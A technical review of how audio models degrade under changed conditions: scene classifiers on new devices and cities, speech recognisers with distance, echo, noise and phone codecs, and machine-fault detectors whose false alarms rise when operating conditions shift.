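Two studies from 2026 used the TAU recordings to measure how much accuracy is lost when a model is trained only on device A. In *Mic Drop*, Dileep, Singh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two pretrained networks, PaSST and the lighter MobileNetV3, on clips from A and tested them on B, C and S1 to S3. With ten-second clips, PaSST's accuracy fell from 82.5% on A to an average of 62.8% on the other five, and MobileNetV3's fell from 83.0% to 49.3%.

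The two networks scored almost the same on the training device, A, so a test on A would not have revealed the 13-point difference elsewhere. A test on the iPhone would not have revealed it either, since MobileNetV3 scored slightly higher there, with 72.0% against 70.2% for PaSST. On S2, MobileNetV3 scored 37.6% and PaSST 56.6%. Each device had only 330 test clips in this split of the data, so each score is uncertain by about five points either way, but the difference on S2 is far larger than that.

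PaSST lost more accuracy between devices when the clips were shorter. With one second of sound, it scored 70.5% on device A and 37.9% on the other devices, a loss of about 33 points, compared with 20 for long clips. MobileNetV3 lost 30 points, slightly less than with long clips, but it started from a lower score on device A and fell to 35.0% on the others.

Dileep, Sharma and Rajan (2026), in *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification*, found a similar loss of about 21 points for PaSST with ten-second clips. A small two-layer network they trained from scratch scored 61.2% on device A and 23.7% to 25.2% on the other five devices. Guessing would score 10%.

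Most of the 2025 challenge entries lost 5 to 8 points on one-second clips, compared with 30 or more in *Mic Drop*. The entrants had about half an hour of recordings from each of five devices besides A, and this variety probably explains much of the difference. They also used techniques to make models less sensitive to the device, so the comparison does not show how much the extra recordings helped on their own.

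### New cities in Europe

Testing in new cities made little difference to accuracy in the 2025 competition. The winner scored 62.1% in the two new cities and 61.4% in the ten familiar ones, and most other teams lost one or two points. Among the best entries, Chen's team had the largest loss, at 2.3 points. With only two new cities in the test, parks or trams that were slightly easier to classify in one of them could explain the winner's small gain, so it isn't evidence that classifiers do better in unfamiliar cities.

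The 2019 results look quite different. In that year's single-device DCASE task, which used only ten-second clips from device A, the winner scored 86.7% in seen cities and 77.9% in new ones, while the baseline scored 66.7% and 46.1%. The recordings come from the same twelve-city collection as in 2025, again with ten cities for development, so the two withheld cities are probably the same.

Too much else changed between the two editions to say why the loss shrank. Model size alone does not explain it, because the 2019 baseline had only two convolutional layers and lost over 20 points. The loss may have shrunk because training for a variety of devices discourages a model from relying on the exact balance of frequencies, which may also vary between cities. Entrants in a single-device task had little reason to train that way. It may also have shrunk because a one-second clip contains fewer details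 peculiar to a city, such as announcements or a stretch of conversation. Nobody has tested either explanation on these entries. Even in 2019, one entry lost only 2.3 points, scoring 76.6% in seen cities and 74.3% in new ones.

### New cities in China

A move from Europe to China had a far larger effect. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Description on IEEE ICME 2024 Grand Challenge*, trained a model on the TAU recordings and tested it on 14,000 recordings from China. It scored 14%, hardly better than guessing among ten scenes. But the recording device and the scenes also changed. The Chinese recordings come from a binaural sound monitor that is not among the TAU devices, and they include restaurants, bars and construction sites, which a model trained on TAU has no labels for. Bai and colleagues do not explain how they scored those clips. If they counted all the clips and the ten scenes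 were equally common, even a perfect model could not have exceeded 70%.

The same Chinese collection supplied the data for a challenge at the 2025 conference of the Asia-Pacific Signal and Information Processing Association (APSIPA). All its recordings come from the same model of recorder, so the challenge did not test classifiers on new devices. Entrants received about 24 hours of ten-second clips from eight cities, with scene labels for only 4.8 hours. The test covered twelve cities, six of them new: Changchun, Guangzhou, Nanchang, Shenyang, Taiyuan and Tianjin. *The APSIPA ASC 2025 Grand Challenge* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best of the nine teams scored 64.4%, against 58.2% for the baseline.

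These official scores combine results from familiar and new cities. To measure the two separately, the second-placed team split the labelled clips into two halves with no city in common, trained on each half in turn and tested on the other. Kawamura, Sera and Ono report in *Evaluation of Low-Frequency Restriction, Pitch-Shift Augmentation, and Average Pooling* that the baseline scored 89.0% on held-out clips from the training cities and 38.5% on clips from the other cities. Accuracy fell least for buses, from 87.5% to 69.6%, while for restaurants it fell from 89.0% to 1.0%.

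The 89.0% is probably too high. Kawamura and colleagues do not mention keeping clips from the same ten-minute recording together when they split the data, so some of the 50-point loss may come from testing on any new recording. They also had to train on half of an already small labelled set.

The Chinese data differ from TAU most importantly in how the scenes are distributed over the cities. The TAU clips are spread about evenly over cities and scenes (*Improving Acoustic Scene Classification with City Features*, 2025). The 2019 version's development data contained 144 clips of every scene from every city. In the Chinese data, each scene has labelled clips from only one to three cities. Every labelled clip from Jinan was recorded at a construction site, every one from Shangrao on a bus and every one from Liupanshui in a restaurant.

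A model that has heard restaurants in only one city has had little chance to learn what restaurants in different cities have in common. It can also do well in training by recognising the city instead of the scene. Always guessing the most common scene in a clip's city would be correct for 47% of the labelled Chinese clips, compared with 10% of the TAU clips, where scenes are evenly distributed across cities.

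An experiment in *ASCMamba*, by the winning team (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), supports the second explanation. The team built one version of its model that received the city and recording time along with the sound, and another that received only the sound. On validation clips with the correct city and time, the first version scored 97.7% and the second 93.8%. When the team replaced city names with names absent from the training data, the first version did worse than the sound-only version, and the gap widened as more names were replaced.

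Bai and colleagues conclude from the challenge that information about city and time can make scene classification more robust. The winning entry, which scored 64.4%, is weak support for that, because Sun and colleagues list it as the version without this information. That version had scored 96.4% on the harder of their two validation sets, whose clips all came from the eight familiar cities.

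## How much worse does speech recognition get with distance, echo, noise and phone lines?

In a quiet room, a distant microphone adds about two to eight wrong words per hundred for most current speech recognisers. When several people talk in the background, the same recognisers get between 39% and 95% of the words wrong. Phone lines add few errors for most systems on read English, but can more than double the errors on conversation in some other languages.

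### One change at a time

Tay and colleagues simulated rooms and phone calls for WildASR, a benchmark from March 2026. They started with recordings of real people and applied one acoustic change at a time, so any rise in errors must come from that change. They tested seven systems: Whisper Large V3, GPT-4o Transcribe, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen2-Audio, Nova 2 and Scribe V1. The speech is in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and includes both sentences read aloud and conversations.

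The table gives word error rates (WER) for English, averaged over all levels of severity. The median is the middle result among the seven systems. For "noise bursts", Tay and colleagues insert three or five bursts of steady noise, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, between stretches of speech. For clipping, they flatten the largest 40% of the values in the recording.

| Change | Read speech, average | Read speech, median | Read speech, worst system | Conversation, average |
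|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 3.6% | 6.0% (Nova 2) | 19.9% |
| Echo | 9.5% | 5.1% | 31.0% (Nova 2) | 31.9% |
| Distance of 4 to 16 metres | 15.8% | 6.5% | 71.0% (Nova 2) | 26.0% |
| Landline codec (G.711) | 10.4% | 4.2% | 48.3% (Qwen2-Audio) | 20.5% |
| Mobile codec (GSM) | 5.2% | 4.3% | 8.8% (Qwen2-Audio) | 22.9% |
| Noise bursts | 6.7% | 5.5% | 11.3% (Scribe V1) | 87.6% |
| Clipping | 15.6% | 8.5% | 60.4% (Nova 2) | 30.6% |

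For read speech, single systems account for most of the largest increases in the average error rate. At a distance, Nova 2 got 71.0% of the words wrong, while the other six systems got between 5.1% and 8.9% wrong. Without Nova 2, the average would be 6.6% instead of 15.8%. Qwen2-Audio similarly raises the landline average, with 48.3% of words wrong. The frequencies that a phone line removes can't easily explain this, because the GSM simulation removes the same ones and Qwen2-Audio got 8.8% wrong there. Most buyers would therefore see a smaller loss than the average, and a few would see a far larger one.

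Conversation is harder to transcribe even without any acoustic change, and noise bursts raise its average WER from 19.9% to 87.6%. The bursts total at most two seconds and fall between stretches of speech, so they don't cover any words. The error rate rose from 19.7% to 138.7% in Japanese and from 19.5% to 140.5% in Korean. For rates to exceed 100%, some systems must have written a lot of text that nobody spoke. Good results on clean speech didn't prevent high error rates on noisy conversations. Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 3.8% on clean read speech across the four languages, but 61.2% on conversations with noise bursts.

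Error rates for Chinese, Japanese and Korean are based on characters instead of words, so only the changes within each language can be compared across languages. These changes vary widely between languages. Distance raised Qwen2-Audio's error rate from 9.1% to 10.1% in Chinese, but from 12.7% to 57.0% in Korean. The systems' rankings also depend on the language. On clipped read speech, Scribe V1 came first of the seven systems in English and fifth in Chinese, while Qwen2-Audio came sixth in English and second in Chinese.

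Testing phone calls with read sentences can also miss most of the errors that phone codecs cause in conversation. The GSM codec raised the average error rate from 5.9% to 7.9% for read Korean, but from 19.5% to 47.6% for Korean conversation.

The speaker's accent and age also affect error rates, but they are not acoustic conditions. Tay and colleagues test them on separate recordings, so they do not affect the figures above.

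All the acoustic changes in WildASR are simulated, and some are severe. Few living rooms are 16 metres long, the largest distance simulated, and a recording with 40% of its values flattened is badly overloaded. In other ways the test is too easy, because real conditions occur together. A call from a car, for example, has engine noise and perhaps lost packets as well as the effect of the codec. The researchers work at Boson AI, a voice-AI company, but none of the seven systems tested is Boson AI's.

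### Paired recordings and a wider range of changes

In WildASR, simulated echo raised the WER of Whisper Large V3 on read English by 2.6 points, from 4.2% to 6.8%. Goswami (2026) found a similar increase, 2.3 points, with a different set of rooms in *Whisper-RIR-Mega*. This benchmark pairs each sentence from LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook readings, with a copy that has one room's echo added but no background noise. On 1,600 test pairs, the increase for five versions of Whisper ranged from 2.3 points for the largest to 15.5 for the smallest.

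However, the error rates behind these increases look wrong. Goswami reports a WER of 29.0% for Whisper Large V3 on the clean sentences, but a character error rate of only 3.07%. Even if each wrong word had only one wrong letter, about 5% of the characters would be wrong. Other researchers measure about 2% WER for the same model on clean audiobook speech. If a scoring fault affected both copies of a sentence equally, it would cancel out in the subtraction, which may be why the 2.3-point increase agrees with WildASR. The increase is still weak evidence on its own. The paper also describes the impulse responses as real in some passages and simulated in others.

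*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of changes. It has 114 test conditions, most of them made from two dozen perturbations at four levels of severity each. The perturbations include background noise, echo, filtering, changes of speed and pitch, musical effects, and noise that an attacker designs to cause errors. Shah and colleagues applied them to English audiobooks, English talks and Spanish audiobooks, and added real recordings of meetings and dinner parties.

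A degradation score allows such different changes to be compared. It divides the rise in WER over clean speech by an estimate of how much the change harms the sound quality, so errors on slightly damaged recordings count for more than errors on badly damaged ones. Lower scores are better, but they are not percentages of words and are useful mainly for ranking.

| Model (English) | WER, clean speech | Score, background noise | Score, rooms and echo | Score, average without attacks |
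|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9% | 4.2 | 11.8 | 15.0 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0% | 4.4 | 15.3 | 17.5 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 3.1 | 4.5 | 13.0 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 19.0 | 37.3 | 42.4 |

Canary led a widely used public ranking of speech recognisers at the time, and Whisper large-v2 was tenth. With echo, Canary's degradation score was more than three times Whisper's. The difference was larger in Spanish, where Canary scored 36.3 and Whisper 5.5, although Canary made fewer errors on clean Spanish (3.2% against 5.8%).

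The averages in the last column are less informative because they depend on which perturbations the benchmark includes. Canary's average is worsened by its score of 15.0 on special effects such as chorus and shifted pitch, where Whisper scores 2.8. Someone choosing a recogniser for a meeting room can compare the scores for echo and noise and ignore those for chorus.

### Loudspeakers in real rooms

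Simulations let researchers change one thing at a time but may leave out something that matters, so Richey, Barrios and colleagues (2018) recorded speech in real rooms for *Voices Obscured in Complex Environmental Settings (VOICES) corpus*. They played 15 hours of audiobook readings by 300 people through a loudspeaker in two furnished rooms, with twelve microphones placed on a table in front of the loudspeaker, across the room, behind an obstacle and on the ceiling. The loudspeaker turned ten degrees every hour to imitate a talker moving their head.

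They repeated the session with a television, with music, and with "babble", nine overlapping voices from three further loudspeakers. They set the speech to about 65 decibels and the added noise to about 50. A recogniser of the time, trained on 500 hours of speech with and without artificial echo, made the following errors in the smaller room, which measured 3.7 by 2.7 metres:

| Recording | WER in 2018 |
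|---|---|
| Original audio | 9.3% |
| Distant microphones, no added noise | 19.0% |
| With television | 27.6% |
| With music | 29.3% |
| With babble | 33.0% |

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) only partly explains these differences. On average across the recordings, the television lowered the SNR by just 1.4 decibels compared with no added noise, yet the WER rose by almost nine points. Television speech covers the same frequencies as the wanted voice, and a recogniser can mistake it for that voice.

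In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested current systems on the same corpus in October and November 2026. They used 100 sentences by 100 speakers, each in four versions: the original audio and three recordings from one distant microphone, with no added noise, with a television and with babble. They streamed the audio to each system in real time, as a dictation app would.

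| System | Original | Distant, no added noise | With television | With babble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom Scribe | 2.3% | 7.7% | 10.3% | 38.7% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.5 Pro | 2.2% | 5.0% | 12.4% | 52.5% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro | 2.3% | 4.8% | 13.2% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2.3% | 10.5% | 16.3% | 50.9% |
| Whisper Large V3 | 2.1% | 4.2% | 17.7% | 62.5% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | 2.8% | 4.6% | 19.4% | 66.6% |
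| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 2.5% | 5.1% | 24.8% | 81.7% |
| Meta Muse Voice Transcribe | 2.4% | 6.5% | 25.6% | 77.5% |
| OpenAI GPT-Live-Transcribe | 3.2% | 8.0% | 29.0% | 85.1% |
| OpenAI GPT-Realtime-Whisper | 3.0% | 8.8% | 41.2% | 93.6% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 4.3% | 10.1% | 50.4% | 94.9% |

Distance alone now does little harm. Whisper Large V3 loses 2.1 points with real echo, close to its losses with echo in WildASR and *Whisper-RIR-Mega*. Background speech remains a serious problem, and even the lowest error rate with babble, 38.7%, is higher than the 2018 recogniser's 33.0%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 2026 clips come from a different room and microphone, and the new systems had to work live. Still, progress on distant speech in quiet rooms is not a reliable guide to performance in rooms full of people.

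The ranking of the systems also depends on the noise. Zoom Scribe loses more accuracy than most systems from distance in a quiet room, but it does best with a television and with babble. Whisper Large V3 is best in the quiet room and fifth with the television. The two systems differ by 0.2 points on the original audio, so a test on clean speech would not have separated them.

With babble, most systems fail by leaving words out. Deepgram Nova-3 missed 93.5% of the words and replaced only 1.3% with wrong ones. Every system added fewer than 7.5% extra words, so none of them transcribed much of the background talk. Gemini's WER was 81.7%, mostly because it returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 babble clips. Mansoor and colleagues scored these as empty transcripts. On the other 33, which were probably easier, its WER was 40.3%.

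Some losses arise before the audio reaches the model. Many apps use a voice activity detector, a small program that decides whether a piece of audio contains speech, and discard the pieces that don't. Mansoor and colleagues ran a second copy of Whisper behind such a detector. Both copies had an error rate of 2.1% on the original audio, but with the distant microphone in a quiet room the copy behind the detector had 11.9% instead of 4.2%. The detector may not be the only cause, since the two installations also cut the audio into segments differently. Still, the result shows that not every loss comes from the recognition model, and that the software around it can add more errors than the distance itself.

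The 2026 results from this corpus come from one room and 100 sentences. The speech was played through a loudspeaker, so it doesn't reflect how people raise their voices or move closer when a room gets noisy. People also seldom speak in complete sentences, as audiobook narrators do.

### Meetings and dinner parties

Recordings of real gatherings avoid these limits, but they make it harder to isolate the effect of distance. In the AMI collection of meetings and the CHiME-6 collection of dinner parties, each speaker wears a microphone while other microphones record the same words from elsewhere in the room.

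Shah and colleagues compared the two versions for many models. For each, they list the rise in errors over clean audiobook speech.

| Model | AMI, close | AMI, distant | CHiME-6, close | CHiME-6, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 15.9 | 29.3 | 21.6 | 48.6 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 13.6 | 31.6 | 26.7 | 53.4 |
| Canary 1B | 13.9 | 31.7 | 28.8 | 55.6 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 30.8 | 59.6 | 61.7 | 86.9 |

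The paper labels these figures as degradation scores, already divided by the loss of quality. But they match the paper's own averages only if they have not yet been divided, so they are probably close to percentage points of WER.

Whisper large-v2 makes about 16 more errors per hundred words in a meeting than on an audiobook, even with a microphone on the speaker's clothes. Moving to the room microphone adds about 13 more. At the dinner parties, it makes about 22 more errors per hundred words than on an audiobook with the close microphone, and the distant one adds a further 27. Much of the difficulty of a meeting therefore comes from the way people talk to each other, with interruptions, unfinished sentences and overlapping voices, and a better microphone will not remove it. Which model does better also depends on how far away the microphone is. In AMI, Parakeet and Canary did better than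 Whisper at close range and worse at a distance.

Close microphones are an imperfect reference too. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026), which uses CHiME-6 and two similar collections, notes that the worn microphones also pick up people nearby, especially the ear-worn ones in CHiME-6. If a recogniser transcribes a neighbour's words from the close recording, the close-microphone error rate rises, and comparing it with the distant one would understate the effect of distance.

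Later editions of the CHiME competition set a broader task. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) reviews 32 entries to CHiME-7, CHiME-8 and NOTSOFAR-1, a companion challenge in offices. It measures how many words the systems get wrong and how well they determine who spoke when, and for the office meetings it also examines summaries made from the transcripts. These tests are better suited to evaluating a complete meeting system than to measuring the effect of a distant microphone, because the results also depend on how a system handles overlapping voices and changes of speaker.

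A microphone's position can matter more than its model. *MUSCAT* (2026), a benchmark of scientific conversations in several languages, recorded the same talk with several devices, including Aria glasses with built-in microphones and a device called OWL. When the English speaker wore the glasses, Whisper did up to 29% better on their recording than on the OWL's. When the English speaker was not wearing them, the glasses gave a higher WER than the OWL, although only their distance and direction from the speaker had changed.

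### A far-field test with unseen recordings

Audiobook readings and the VOiCES recordings have been public for years, and current models may have trained on them. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using new, unreleased recordings. Fifteen people read English sentences in an echo-free chamber, which gave 889 usable clips. Saini and colleagues then simulated how each clip would sound in 14 furnished rooms, including living rooms, offices, classrooms and restaurants, with one or two sources of noise. The microphone was on average four metres from the talker.

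Thirteen of the fifteen readers are not native English speakers, but every reader appears in every condition, so accent cannot explain the differences between conditions. The table shows results for the top 15 of 24 models, all openly available.

| Condition | SNR | Mean WER | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, no echo | not applicable | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Distant, little noise | 14 dB or more | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
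| Distant, moderate noise | 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| Distant, strong noise | −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |
| Moving talker, little noise | 14 dB or more | 11.5% | 8.2% | 16.8% |
| Moving talker, moderate noise | 8 to 12 dB | 23.2% | 15.3% | 32.3% |
| Moving talker, strong noise | −2 to 6 dB | 43.5% | 30.7% | 60.0% |

Mean WER roughly doubles from close speech to distant speech with little noise, and roughly doubles again with each increase in noise. The models are within 1.6 points of each other on close speech but almost 29 points apart in strong noise. WER rises by only one to three points when the talker walks around. This increase was largest in moderate noise, although Saini and colleagues had expected it to be largest in strong noise. They suggest that strong noise already causes so many errors that it hides the effect of movement.

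These losses are larger than those in WildASR, where the median system's error rate rose from 3.6% to 6.5% at a distance. The main reason is probably noise, which WildASR leaves out of its distance test.

Saini and colleagues checked their simulation against a real office. They measured 44 impulse responses in the office, with bare walls, furniture and sound-absorbing panels, and simulated the same 44. The models averaged 29.0% WER with the measured responses and 27.7% with the simulated ones. The two results usually differed by a point or two for individual models, but the difference reached 12.7 points for one of the less robust models outside the leading 15. The paper does not give the office's noise level, so the effect of the room alone cannot be determined from the 29.0% figure.

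This agreement supports the use of simulation in tests, but it comes from a single office, and all but one of the researchers work at Treble Technologies, which makes the simulator. The benchmark also excludes commercial systems that run only on their providers' servers, because testing them would mean sending the providers the secret recordings. For those systems, the VOiCES results of Mansoor and colleagues are more useful, although the sentences in VOiCES are public.

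### What an average hides

Suppose two recognisers each transcribe 100 ten-word sentences and make 100 word errors, so both have a WER of 10%. The first gets one word wrong in every sentence, and a reader can usually guess what the speaker meant. The second gets 80 sentences completely right and half the words wrong in the other 20, so a voice assistant that uses it to act on each sentence would fail outright one time in five.

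The 90th percentile, or P90, distinguishes the two recognisers. It is the error rate that nine utterances in ten do not exceed. In the example, P90 is 10% for the first and 50% for the second.

Tay and colleagues gradually increased the echo in read English and Chinese speech and plotted Qwen2-Audio's overall WER and P90. Overall WER rose slowly, while P90 rose faster and results varied more between utterances. The added echo left many sentences nearly intact and ruined a growing number of others, rather than adding a few errors to each. Overall WER could therefore still look acceptable when some users were already getting useless transcripts.

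They also mark the "elbow" of the P90 curve, where it begins to climb more steeply as echo increases. They propose this amount of echo as a practical limit, beyond which a voice assistant could ask the user to repeat the sentence instead of acting on a doubtful transcript. The published curves cover one system and one kind of change, so an installer would need to draw new curves for their own system and rooms.

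Averages can also hide differences between people. Mansoor and colleagues tested 107 speakers who read the same passage in a normal voice and in a whisper. Whispering changes the voice rather than the recording conditions, but the errors are distributed in a similar way. AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro had an average WER of 8.1% on the whispers, but its WER was 20% or more for 17 of the 107 speakers. In a separate test with 16 whispered messages, the same system cut off at least the last three words of 4 messages. A missing ending leaves no visible gap in the text, so the sender may not notice it.

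## Why do machine-fault detectors raise false alarms when operating conditions change?

A machine-fault detector measures only how unfamiliar a sound is. A healthy machine that runs at a new speed or near a new source of noise can therefore get a higher anomaly score than a faulty one and trigger a false alarm.

*MIMII DUE* (Tanabe, Purohit and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a factory conveyor whose motor speed follows product demand. Recordings made in autumn might cover only 200 to 300 revolutions per minute, but the detector has to work all year, at speeds from 100 to 400. The background noise also changes with demand.

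### The DCASE task

Entrants in the DCASE machine-sound task train on 1,000 clips of healthy machines for each machine type, 990 from the source domain and ten from the target domain. The organisers don't disclose which domain a test clip comes from, so entrants must use one threshold for both. The final test also uses new types of machine. In 2026, entrants developed their systems on fans, gearboxes, bearings, slide rails, valves and toy cars, and the organisers then tested them on a toy drone, a toothbrush, a sewing machine, a sander and a blower. Nishida and colleagues explain that a customer may own a single machine of an unfamiliar kind and have no recordings of its faults with which to tune a detector.

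The organisers introduced these rules in stages. In 2020, entrants had to learn from healthy sounds alone, but the training and test conditions matched. In 2021, the conditions differed, but entrants still knew the domain of each test clip. In 2022, the organisers withheld that information and required a single threshold. In 2023, they tested on new machine types, and in 2024 they stopped giving operating details, such as speed, for some machines. In 2025, they added 100 clips per machine type that contain either the machine without noise or the noise without the machine (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2025, *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2*). A factory can make such recordings only when it can stop the machine or its neighbours, so in 2026 the organisers replaced them with simultaneous recordings from a second microphone, farther from the machine.

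### Recorded, replayed and simulated sounds

The faults in these datasets are real, but researchers caused them deliberately by damaging the machines or running them incorrectly, for instance at too high a voltage. For MIMII DUE, Tanabe and colleagues recorded industrial machines away from the factory and digitally added noise from real factories. They recorded the gearboxes and slide rails in an echo-free chamber, so they also added simulated room echo to those recordings. *MIMII DG* (Dohi, Nishida and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor with more operating conditions, which the same group at Hitachi made using a similar method.

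ToyADMOS2, another source of the challenge's data, contains recordings of miniature machines damaged to controlled degrees. IMAD-DS covers two machines and adds readings from an accelerometer and a gyroscope, which sense movement and rotation. Some of the 2024 challenge recordings come from the same set-up as IMAD-DS.

For 2026, the organisers recorded noise in factories and suburbs, played it through loudspeakers in the corners of a laboratory, and re-recorded it with the same two microphones they used for the machines. They used this procedure for all five machine types in the final test, but only for the fan and one of two sets of toy cars in the development data. For the other five development sets, they combined older recordings with impulse responses measured in the laboratory.

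These methods give every clip a reliable label and a known condition, but they can't show how often a detector would raise false alarms in a working factory, where speed, load and noise may all change at once and faults develop slowly.

### How the autoencoder produces a score

The organisers' baseline is the autoencoder described earlier, which scores a clip by how far its output differs from its input. DCASE's *Noise-aware Unsupervised Anomalous Sound Detection for Machine Condition Monitoring* (2026) sets out the details:

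1. Each input of 640 numbers covers about a fifth of a second of the near microphone's recording, in five overlapping slices of 128 bands.
2. Four layers of 128 units each lead to a bottleneck of only eight units. Four more layers and an output layer expand these eight numbers to 640 again.
3. Training reduces the difference between input and output over 100 passes through the healthy clips.
4. The threshold comes from a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive numbers, fitted to the scores of healthy clips. It is the value that 90% of the distribution lies below, so about 10% of healthy clips should set off a false alarm if they resemble the training clips.

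The network cannot copy 640 numbers using only eight, so it has to rely on regularities in the training sounds, such as bands that always rise and fall together. A change of speed breaks these regularities by moving energy from some bands to others, whereas a new microphone adds a nearly constant amount to each band. If a motor turns 25% faster, one of its tones may rise from 1,000 to 1,250 hertz, about seven of the 128 bands higher. If the network reproduces the tone in its old place, it makes errors at both the old and new positions. A worn part that adds only a faint rattle may cause less error than this change of speed.

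The ten target clips do little to prevent this. They make up 1% of the training data, so reproducing them well hardly lowers the average error.

### When healthy machines score higher than faulty ones

The challenge's formula gives each domain its own AUC. It pairs the healthy clips of that domain with the faulty clips of both. Nishida and colleagues report the baseline's results on the 2026 development data, averaged over five training runs:

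| Machine | What differs between domains | AUC, source | AUC, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy car, recorded | Car model, speed, microphone | 75.6% | 37.9% |
| Toy car, simulated | Car model, speed, microphone | 69.6% | 61.2% |
| Fan, recorded | Wind speed | 61.5% | 46.9% |
| Gearbox, simulated | Product | 68.2% | 49.8% |
| Slide rail, simulated | Speed | 67.3% | 45.1% |
| Bearing, simulated | Speed | 62.3% | 59.6% |
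| Valve, simulated | Opening and closing pattern | 67.7% | 68.8% |

For the recorded toy cars, the baseline gives a faulty clip a higher anomaly score than a healthy source clip in 75.6% of pairs, but a higher score than a healthy target clip in only 37.9%. Random scores would give 50% in both cases, so the baseline usually rates healthy cars in the new conditions as more abnormal than faulty cars.

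Scores fell by only 8 points on the simulated toy cars, compared with 38 on the recorded ones, although the same three things change in both sets. Simulation may make the task too easy, as it seems to for scene classifiers on new devices. But the two sets may also differ in the cars and speeds they include, so this comparison alone is weak evidence for that explanation.

The baseline's second scoring mode, selective Mahalanobis, gives less weight to errors that vary a lot on healthy clips. It calculates the result once with statistics from the source clips and once with those from the target clips, then keeps the smaller value. This raised the target AUC for the recorded toy cars to 53.2% with the same network, so the network alone does not account for the very low figure. On the final test machines, however, this mode did worse overall than the simple mode, with an official score of 54.8%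 against 59.8%.

MIMII DG shows which changes impair detection most, because its recordings isolate one change at a time. Dohi and colleagues tested an autoencoder of the same design on 15 such changes, and its average AUC fell from 67.2% on source clips to 54.0% on target clips. The table omits three changes to valves, where the autoencoder scored close to chance even on source clips. The SNR here is the level of the machine sound relative to the added noise.

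| Machine | What changes | SNR | AUC, source | AUC, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rail | Factory noise | −12 dB | 86.7% | 38.8% |
| Fan | Another machine in the background | −6 dB | 84.7% | 39.4% |
| Fan | Factory noise | −12 dB | 71.7% | 44.7% |
| Slide rail | Speed | −6 dB | 81.9% | 58.0% |
| Slide rail | Acceleration | −3 dB | 67.9% | 50.3% |
| Fan | Noise level | 3 to −15 dB | 80.5% | 63.5% |
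| Bearing | Microphone position | 12 dB | 71.0% | 61.0% |
| Gearbox | Individual gearbox | −12 dB | 75.4% | 65.6% |
| Gearbox | Weight it lifts | −12 dB | 67.7% | 58.1% |
| Gearbox | Voltage | −6 dB | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Bearing | Speed | 12 dB | 57.5% | 63.1% |
| Bearing | Factory noise | 12 dB | 42.3% | 52.9% |

The three largest losses in AUC come from new background noise, not from changes in the machine. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −12 dB, the noise has about 16 times as much energy as the machine's sound, so the detector mostly models the factory noise. When noise from another factory replaces it, almost everything in the recording is unfamiliar. The same kind of change did not lower the AUC for the bearings, whose sound was 16 times stronger than the noise, but the autoencoder already did worse than chance on them in the source domain. Installers should therefore consider neighbouring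 machines as well as the one the detector monitors.

Changes in the machine's own operation had uneven effects. For both the gearbox's voltage and the slide rail's speed, half of the target settings lie between settings in the training data. The AUC held steady for the gearbox but fell by 24 points for the slide rail, so recording a wide range of settings does not guarantee that the detector will work well at settings in between.

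Other designs also perform worse when conditions change. Dohi and colleagues trained MobileNetV2, a small image-recognition network, to tell apart the three sets of recordings for each machine type. Its anomaly score rises when it cannot confidently assign a clip to one of the sets. On average, its AUC fell from 68.7% to 56.4%, almost the same drop as the autoencoder's. On the slide rail, its AUC fell from 72.7% to 32.9% with new factory noise.

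Tanabe and colleagues compared the sounds directly, without a detector, by plotting the spectrograms of MIMII DUE as points on a plane, with similar sounds close together. In many of the plots, healthy and faulty clips shared a cluster, while clips from the two domains formed separate clusters. Such plots distort distances, but both they and the AUC figures indicate that the change in conditions often alters the sound more than the fault does.

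### One threshold for two conditions

A detector that can recognise faults in both domains may still fail if its scores are higher in one of them. Suppose the scores of healthy source clips follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A threshold of 1.26 then gives 10% false alarms. If the scores of healthy target clips have the same spread but a mean of 1.5, 89% of those clips exceed the threshold.

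Now suppose that a fault adds 0.6 to the score in either domain. Within each domain, a faulty clip outscores a healthy one in 98% of pairs, which is excellent. The trouble is that no single threshold suits both:

| | Source domain | Target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, healthy | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean score, faulty | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| False alarms at threshold 1.26 | 10% | 89% |
| Faults caught at threshold 1.26 | 96% | almost 100% |
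| False alarms at threshold 1.76 | under 0.1% | 10% |
| Faults caught at threshold 1.76 | 22% | 96% |

The higher threshold fixes the false alarms in the target domain but misses 78% of the faults in the source domain. Scores can also shift downwards. If healthy target clips centred on 0.7 instead, the lower threshold would produce almost no false alarms in the target domain, but it would miss 41% of the faults. Nobody would notice these misses until a machine failed.

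A detector that scores consecutive ten-second clips makes 8,640 decisions a day. With a 10% false-alarm rate, a healthy machine would set off 864 alarms a day, so a factory would need a much higher threshold or a rule that waits for several alarms in a row. Such a rule filters out false alarms caused by chance fluctuations, but it does not help when new conditions raise the score of every clip.

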